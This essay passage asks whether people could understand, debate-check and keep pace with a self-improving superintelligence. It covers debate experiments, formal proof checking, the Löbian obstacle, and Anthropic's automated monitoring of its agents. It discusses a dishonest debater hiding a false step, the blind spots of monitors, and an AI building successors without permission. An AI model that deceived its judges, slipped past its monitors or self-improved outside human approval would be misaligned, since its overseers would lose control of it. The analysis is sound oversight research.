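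Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge needs to read only this little on essentially every problem that debate can settle efficiently. But their proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, and this creates a serious problem that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) traces to work by Barnes in 2020. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 1,000-step argument with one false step, and neither side has enough computing power to find it. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but can't say where the argument fails. The judge then can't tell this case from one where the argument is sound and the opponent refuses to concede.

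Researchers have changed the rules of debate to deal with this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a version in which the honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, but it works for fewer problems. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator judges how likely each is to be true. An honest prover can win with a *stable* argument, roughly one whose conclusion still holds if these estimates are slightly wrong. Unstable arguments are rejected even when they are correct, because the method can't distinguish them from deceptive ones. People who relied on it might therefore have to do without some of a superintelligence's best arguments.

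Experiments with human judges have given modest support so far. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in short written debates. Across the experiments, 507 people judged which claim was true, and about half of them began with a mistaken view of the general topic.

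| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge reads a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge questions a single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several judges read a debate and cast weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped, but 57.6 per cent accuracy is far from reliable when guessing would give 50 per cent. The single adviser was also a weak comparison, because it had to defend whichever claim it was given, true or false. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not endorse can make the single-adviser method look worse than it is.

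In a further test, people read a debate about one claim and then judged a related claim that the debaters hadn't discussed. This comes closer to testing whether they had understood the subject. The share of correct answers rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. Carro and colleagues count this as a benefit that carries over to related claims, but by their own statistics the difference could easily be due to chance.

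Carro and colleagues report that debate worked best in earlier experiments when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, because they could quote the relevant passages. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A judge facing a superintelligence might lack the ability to weigh the evidence, and reading more of it would not provide that ability.

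### Being sure without understanding

Arthur ends his exchange with Merlin almost certain that the two networks differ, but with no idea how. Merlin's answers only identified the network Arthur had picked, which Arthur already knew. Aaronson points out that Arthur can't convince anyone else, since an outsider can't know that they didn't arrange the answers beforehand. Computer scientists call this kind of exchange a *zero-knowledge proof*. Assuming that certain codes are unbreakable, every theorem with an ordinary proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. Someone who had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, could convince experts that it was true while revealing nothing about the proof except a limit on its length.

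Mathematicians have argued about a less extreme case since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. Their strategy is easy to follow. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that each arrangement can be replaced with a smaller one so that, if four colours are enough for the new map, they are enough for the original. Four colours must be enough for the new map, because it is smaller than the smallest map that needs five. They are therefore enough for the original too, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five.

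The computer needed more than a thousand hours, and no person could repeat its work by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof, unlike a traditional one, is not *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician cannot go through all of it. In his view, people who accept the theorem are relying partly on an experiment in which a machine ran a program and reported success. Paul Teller replied that mathematicians need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes it a proof.

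Later work removed most of the doubt about whether the theorem is true. A team led by Neil Robertson cut the list to 633 arrangements in 1997, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier finished verifying the whole argument with a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. But nobody has found a short reason why every arrangement on the list passes the test, so mathematicians who understand the strategy still have to rely on a computer for the cases.

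On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems. Most of the results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also published versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant like the one Gonthier used.

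Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others within a day of publication. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, only about 300 of the results had Lean versions, and researchers said that checking everything could take years.

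Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who had proved one of the results, about the Riemann hypothesis, would deserve "an instant Fields Medal". But Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

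These proofs may still be within human understanding. The mathematician was complaining about the writing, and badly written proofs can contain good ideas. Experts have also had the manuscripts for only a few weeks, and they often take months or years to absorb a major result by a human. People edited the most prominent proof, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable, which suggests that they could follow at least some of it. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding the results. Deutsch's view will look stronger if mathematicians find short, clear versions of most of these proofs over the next few years, and Yampolskiy's will look stronger if they are left with hundreds of theorems that Lean accepts and nobody can explain.

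A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. A mistake in one definition can make the formal version of a deep conjecture trivial, and Lean will still accept the proof.

### Machines that explain machines

People who can't explain a superintelligence themselves might ask another AI to explain it. They would then need a reason to trust the second AI. A third could check the second, but someone would have to check the third. Errors could also build up. If each AI in a chain of ten passes on an explanation faithfully 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the explanation has about a 60 per cent chance of reaching the end intact.

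The Information Age writer ran into a small version of this problem when he asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that is already public, about one of the high-profile results. The response described the proof as "a serious hallucination". A reader who can't follow the proof now has conflicting answers from two AI systems and no obvious reason to prefer either.

For mathematical proofs, the chain can end at a machine that people understand. Lean checks every proof with a small core program called a *kernel*, which applies a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel doesn't have to be as capable as whatever wrote the proof, because it only checks the proof and doesn't have to find it. People can read the kernel's code, and anyone who doubts it can write their own checker and compare the results.

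Nobody has written down exact rules for deciding whether an explanation of a superintelligence is faithful, or whether a person has understood it. People can still test an explanation, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with one of California and the model answered "Sacramento". But an AI's explanation could pass every such test that people thought of and still be wrong about other cases. This could happen even if the AI were honest, since most of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by sampling fitted the sampled images but failed on others nearby.

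Debate shortens the chain by giving a second AI a reason to find the first one's mistakes and leaving a human to judge a single point. Developers might prefer AI judges, because human time is expensive. But Carro and colleagues found no reliable benefit when weaker models judged the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though the fall might be due to chance. In some panels of identical AI judges, judges who started in the minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it. So far, experiments give little support for a chain in which each AI supervises a slightly stronger one.

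### Enlarging the human mind

Deutsch would avoid relying on other minds by adding speed and memory to our own. The most obvious way is to connect the brain to a computer, but the limit of 10 bits a second may get in the way. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* suggests that a better connection might not help people form their next thought any sooner. Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. He added that nobody really knows why the limit exists, so his view is closer to a guess than a prediction.

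If a person could run as software, they could avoid the limit because their whole mind would speed up. Suppose such a person thought a million times faster than we do but still took in 10 bits for every second they experienced. They could read all the weights of Mistral Large 4 in about 19 days, but it would feel to them like 53,000 years. To make any use of what they read, they would also need other changes to their mind, including a far larger memory.

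This leads to the objection that the enlarged mind would understand the superintelligence, but we still wouldn't. Whether this is right seems to depend on how the added parts work. If a device finds a pattern in how a thousand things affect each other and sends its owner a one-line summary, the owner knows only the summary. But if the owner can use the whole pattern in their own thinking, notice where it fails and apply it to new cases, as easily as they use their own memories, it would be odd to deny that they understand it.

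Deutsch can also point out that we still count people as the same after they change a great deal. A six-year-old who can't follow relativity may grow up to teach it. But the adult still couldn't explain relativity to a six-year-old, and enlarged people might likewise be unable to explain a superintelligence to anyone who hadn't been through the same changes. Everyone else would have to decide whether to trust them.

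## Whether analysis could keep pace with a mind that improves itself

The estimates so far assume that a mind stays the same while people study it. A superintelligence that could do AI research might replace itself with a better version before anyone had finished explaining the old one. If each version went on to design a better one, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, people might only understand versions that were no longer in use.

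### The argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who defined the ultraintelligent machine in 1965, also gave the best-known argument for runaway self-improvement. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

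The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument as three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse.

It follows that there will be superintelligence before too long. Each premise has the proviso that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities, and "soon" can mean decades.

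Good's reasoning, which supports the third premise, depends on what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total increase will never reach 22 per cent. Chalmers accepts that the thesis could hold on one measure of intelligence and fail on another.

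Chalmers considers several obstacles to self-improvement besides diminishing returns. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything cleverer than themselves. Machines might get better at programming without getting better at science or anything else we care about. A war or an energy shortage might stop the process. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines would lack the motivation to continue or would choose not to.

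Some of these obstacles would help analysts. Diminishing returns would give them more time to study each version or less change to explain. If only programming ability improved, a new version might have few concepts its predecessor lacked.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, examined the older doubt that unlimited self-improvement by a machine is a "bootstrap fallacy". For half a century, programs designed to learn and improve themselves had stopped improving, often at a disappointingly low level. Hall replied that the scientific community has been improving itself for centuries and shows no sign of an upper bound. He argued that if we can build a machine as intelligent as a person, we can build one that works like a whole community of scientists. By the same argument, the scientists analysing the machine could keep improving too, but we can't infer from it whether they would improve as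 fast as the machine.

### A race between versions and explanations

If people need A weeks to analyse one version of a mind, and a new version appears every V weeks, about A/V new versions appear during each analysis.

According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, models that led its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026 stayed in the lead for a median of seven weeks, so let V be 7 weeks. Nobody has completed an analysis of such a model, so any value for A is a guess. Suppose it is 26 weeks, which is probably optimistic given that researchers spend hours on a single short prompt. Three newer versions would then overtake the model, in weeks 7, 14 and 21, before the analysts had fully explained it.

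Successive models from human developers are only a stand-in for self-improvement, because people still direct the research, and when a rival company takes the lead, its model was not developed from the previous leader. A mind that redesigned itself might change much more often than every seven weeks, or less often if improvements became hard to find.

A single team would finish two analyses a year while seven new versions appeared. Four teams taking turns could explain every version, because each would get a new one only every 28 weeks, but every explanation would still arrive half a year after the version appeared. To shorten the delay, the teams would have to divide the work on a single version, which is difficult if its parts depend heavily on each other.

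### Analysts who speed up too

The analysts could use the same AI systems that speed up development. If A and V both halve, A/V stays at 3.7, so the analysts remain the same number of versions behind. This assumes that every part of the analysis gets faster. If only some parts do, the slowest remaining part limits the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck as the company's model Claude wrote more of its code.

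Suppose computers do 25 of the 26 weeks of analysis, and people spend one week reading and questioning the results. In each row of this table, the computers and the developers are eight times faster than in the row above, but people read at the same speed:

| New version every | Computers' share of the analysis | People's share | New versions per analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 25 weeks | 1 week | 3.7 |
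| 6 days | 22 days | 1 week | 4.7 |
| 18 hours | 2.7 days | 1 week | 12.7 |
| 2.3 hours | 8.2 hours | 1 week | 77 |

Reading accounts for little of the delay at first, but for nearly all of it by the last row. Shorter reports would take less time to read, but they would leave more out. If a person takes in about 10 bits a second, as Zheng and Meister estimated, a report that can be absorbed in 2.3 hours would contain only about 83,000 bits, or roughly ten kilobytes.

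### Explanations that carry over

Analysts wouldn't have to start again with every version if most of the old explanation still applied. If a full analysis takes A weeks and a fraction r of the old explanation carries over, the remaining work takes (1 − r) × A weeks. With A at 26 and a new version every 7 weeks, the analysts can keep up if r is at least 73 per cent. They also have to find out which parts have changed, and if that takes three weeks each time, r has to be at least 85 per cent.

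Some evidence suggests that explanations of a model still apply after the model changes. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues studied language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over the course of their training. The parts that carried out a task, such as choosing the right pronoun, sometimes changed during training, but the overall method mostly stayed the same. Models of different sizes also tended to use similar methods. However, the tasks were easy, and the models all had the same basic design.

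Also in 2024, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *crosscoder*, a tool that learns a single set of features for two models. Researchers can use it to identify which features the models share and which only one has, and then concentrate on the differences. But Julian Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that the usual way of training a crosscoder could make a shared feature seem to belong to only one model. They were comparing a model before and after its developers trained it to hold conversations, a much smaller change than a new design.

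Other evidence is less encouraging. The small networks that learned to add on a 113-hour clock used at least two methods, or perhaps two versions of one method. A self-improving mind could also abandon its design altogether, and tools made for neurons and layers would be of little use on a successor that had neither.

A high value of r can also be misleading. Suppose 95 per cent of the explanation carries over to a successor that is much better at science. Whatever makes the successor better is probably in the other 5 per cent, which might be harder to work out than all the rest. The analysts would then still have most of their work to do.

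### Intervals that keep shrinking

If each version also designs its successor faster, the intervals shrink. Suppose the first takes seven weeks and each of the others takes half as long as the one before:

7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + 0.875 + … = 14 weeks

Every version, however many there are, appears within 14 weeks. The analysts would still have 12 weeks of work left on the original.

Ray Solomonoff made an argument of this kind in 1985. Chalmers quotes a short 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machines as intelligent as people double their speed after two years, then after one more year, then after six more months, and so on. Their speed would double without limit within four years. Yudkowsky no longer endorses his 1996 estimate of when this would happen.

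Physical limits would end any such series. In the seven-week example, the 20th version would take about eight seconds to produce, and the 60th about seven trillionths of a second. Light travels about two millimetres in that time, so a signal couldn't cross an ordinary chip. Chalmers agrees that speed and intelligence couldn't increase forever, but he thinks both could still go far beyond human levels.

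Once the series of changes ended, the last version would stay the same, and the analysts could study it for as long as they liked. The race model therefore gives no reason to think they could never understand it, even though they would have understood nothing while the changes were happening.

If improvements get harder to find, the intervals might grow. Suppose they double, from 7 weeks to 14, then 28, then 56, so that new versions appear in weeks 7, 21, 49 and 105. A single team that began each analysis on the newest version would finish its third in week 78. It would then have explained the version in use, with 27 weeks left before the next one was due.

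### How much AI speeds up AI research

Whether the intervals shrink or grow depends on how much a better AI helps researchers make the next one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this with *elasticities*. An elasticity of 0.5 means when one quantity rises by 1 per cent, another rises by about 0.5 per cent.

In their basic model, better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They change how hard it is to find the next improvement, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the research. Progress keeps accelerating by itself, without any more researchers or chips, if

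direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1

where each effect is an elasticity. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, and the other two are 0.5 and 0.6. The sum is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the rate of progress falls unless people keep adding researchers or chips. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the 0.6 rises to 1.4, the sum becomes 1.1 and progress speeds up by itself. These numbers are invented, but they show why Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. A machine can design a better one without setting off an explosion.

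Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate from real data. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They think it has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

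They also expect temporary growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI cuts one of them to a thousandth of that. The total falls from 100 units to 50.05, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Further improvements to the same process would then achieve almost nothing. If progress came in such spurts, analysts might fall behind for a while and then catch up. Shortages of data, of computing power for experiments, or of people with good research judgement could also slow progress.

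Two of the economists work at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI. In an informal note, METR (2026) found no overwhelming reason to expect an acceleration to fizzle out, and couldn't rule out one that was both rapid and extended. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical. It accepts that AI models will become central to their own development, but predicts that waste and repetition will increase as companies use more agents, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

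The most detailed figures from inside a company come from Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March. "Leading" is the second-highest level on a scale from Epoch AI, and means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not reach the highest level, full autonomy, in any of the work Anthropic measured.

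If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74 per cent of the time, making it about 1.35 times faster. Claude's share of the work doesn't determine the actual speedup, which could be larger because Claude also collaborates on most of the remaining work, or smaller if people have to spend time checking what it does. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

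However, it may be a mistake to wait for full autonomy. In an outside review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR objected that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. METR also doubted evidence from staff surveys, because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives "20XX?" as the date for the stage at which agents build and train their own successors. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks it unlikely that progress will stall before then, because it sees no sign of the trend flattening. The company thinks it is currently on a path where AI makes research much more efficient but people still choose the direction.

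### Trusting a smarter successor

A mind that designs its own successor has a version of the same problem. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares asked how an AI could reason reliably about future versions of itself that were far more intelligent. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), if an AI could predict in detail what its successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor. It therefore has to rely on more general reasons for trusting the successor.

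People already reason this way about machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win.

It is surprisingly hard to turn such general reasons into a proof. Imagine an AI that acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a successor with the same axioms and the same rule, but a faster search for proofs. It can prove that the successor will press a certain button only after finding a proof that this is safe. To conclude that the successor's action will be safe, it needs one more step, which we can call the trust step: *if these axioms prove that pressing the button is safe, then pressing it is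 safe.*

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove the trust step only for statements that it can already prove. His argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, then pressing the button is safe", and suppose that the axioms prove the trust step.

1. If L has a proof, then the axioms can also prove that L has a proof, because checking a proof is a simple calculation.
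2. Together with L itself, this gives a proof that pressing the button is safe.
3. By the trust step, pressing the button is then safe.
4. We have shown that if L has a proof, pressing the button is safe. But this is exactly L, so we have just proved L.
5. L therefore has a proof, and it follows that pressing the button is safe.

The argument does not depend on what the button does, so if the axioms proved a trust step for every statement, they would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent AI of this kind can therefore trust its successor only about actions that it has itself already proved safe, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find more proofs. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

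One way round this obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms, since a stronger set can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But an AI that started with ten extra axioms could trust a line of only ten successors, and each could prove less than the one before. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) worked on a method that can use this kind of reasoning many times, and partly implemented it in software that checks proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, so the obstacle remains even for real machines, which can't search for proofs of unlimited length.

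The obstacle is weaker outside mathematics. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real AI systems would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. An AI that accepted 99.9 per cent confidence in each successor could keep improving itself, though the small risks would add up over many generations.

A self-improving AI might also know less about its successor than we would expect. People train neural networks without understanding how they work, and an AI could train its successor in the same way. If it wanted the successor to share its goals, it would have a reason to wait until it had analysed the successor. Chalmers mentions the possibility that advanced AI systems might decide that creating successors was not in their interests. We can't count on an AI to wait, because one that cared only about its successor's abilities would not have this reason.

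People could also rely on general reasons when they had no time for a full analysis. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), suggests requiring every change a program makes to itself to come with a proof that the changed program still has some property people have specified. A small checker, like Lean's kernel, could check these proofs as new versions appeared. This is the most promising way to keep pace, but it covers only properties that someone can define exactly. People could have no idea how the hundredth version thought, even if they were sure that it still never deleted its own records.

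### A saved copy and a running mind

Self-improvement doesn't make any particular version of a mind harder to understand. If developers save a copy of each version, people can study it for centuries after a successor replaces it. Neither Aaronson's conjecture nor Deutsch's claim depends on when people do the analysis.

A complete archive of the mind's versions might make the latest one easier to understand, because each version would show what its successor started from. If each version took 26 weeks to analyse, one team would need 20 years to work through forty of them. But the team might then understand the fortieth, even if nobody could have understood it without studying the others.

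People who want to control a running mind can't wait 20 years for an explanation, because they need it before they decide whether to let the mind do something. A saved copy also lacks anything the mind has learned since the copy was made. To reconstruct how the mind has changed, people would need a record of everything it received from outside, including messages from other AI systems.

Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents shows how little of this work people can do themselves. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at once on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, usually within seconds. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Another automated system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for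 further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

This is a sensible way to use people's time, but it produces very little understanding. A monitor can detect that an agent is trying to delete a database even if nobody knows why. Monitoring works best for dangers that people have anticipated, and a much more capable mind might do harm in ways that neither people nor their monitors would recognise.

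### What slowing down would buy

People could also try to keep up by slowing development. In the simple model, they keep up if the time between versions, V, is at least as long as the time needed to analyse one, A. With A at 26 weeks, new versions would have to appear at least 26 weeks apart instead of seven. A single pause of 19 weeks would let the analysts finish with one version before the next appeared, but they would fall behind again once development returned to its old pace.

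Developers might also have to slow down over time. If each version took 20 per cent longer to analyse than the last, after ten versions an analysis would take 161 weeks, and developers would have to wait about three years between versions.

A pause has a more lasting effect if people use it to improve their methods. If they found a way to do the analysis in seven weeks, they could keep up at the original pace. Developers could also move computing power from making AI more capable to understanding it. Anthropic told reporters that in a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. It called this figure conservative because work that helped safety and capability equally counted as capability work.

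Suppose all of that 6 per cent went to analysis, and both analysis and development ran at speeds proportional to their computing power. Doubling the share to 12 per cent would cut A from 26 weeks to 13 but lengthen V only from 7 weeks to about 7.5. The analysts would be 1.7 versions behind instead of 3.7. Real research doesn't scale this neatly, and people would still have to read the results, but a company that uses little of its computing power for analysis can greatly increase that share without slowing development much.

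No pause would help with decisions that have no explanation shorter than the whole computation, or with concepts that are closed to us.

A slowdown would also have to apply to all the leading developers. If only one of them waited, its rivals would continue to release new versions, and nobody would have analysed the most capable mind. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both urged a slower pace in September. Amodei wanted government regulation, while Altman argued that companies would pace themselves safely. President Donald Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

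All of these proposals assume that people decide when the next version appears. At Anthropic they still do, since a person supervises even the work that Claude leads. If a mind could design, train and start its own successor without permission, people could no longer choose V. They would have to decide how much analysis to do before they gave it that ability.
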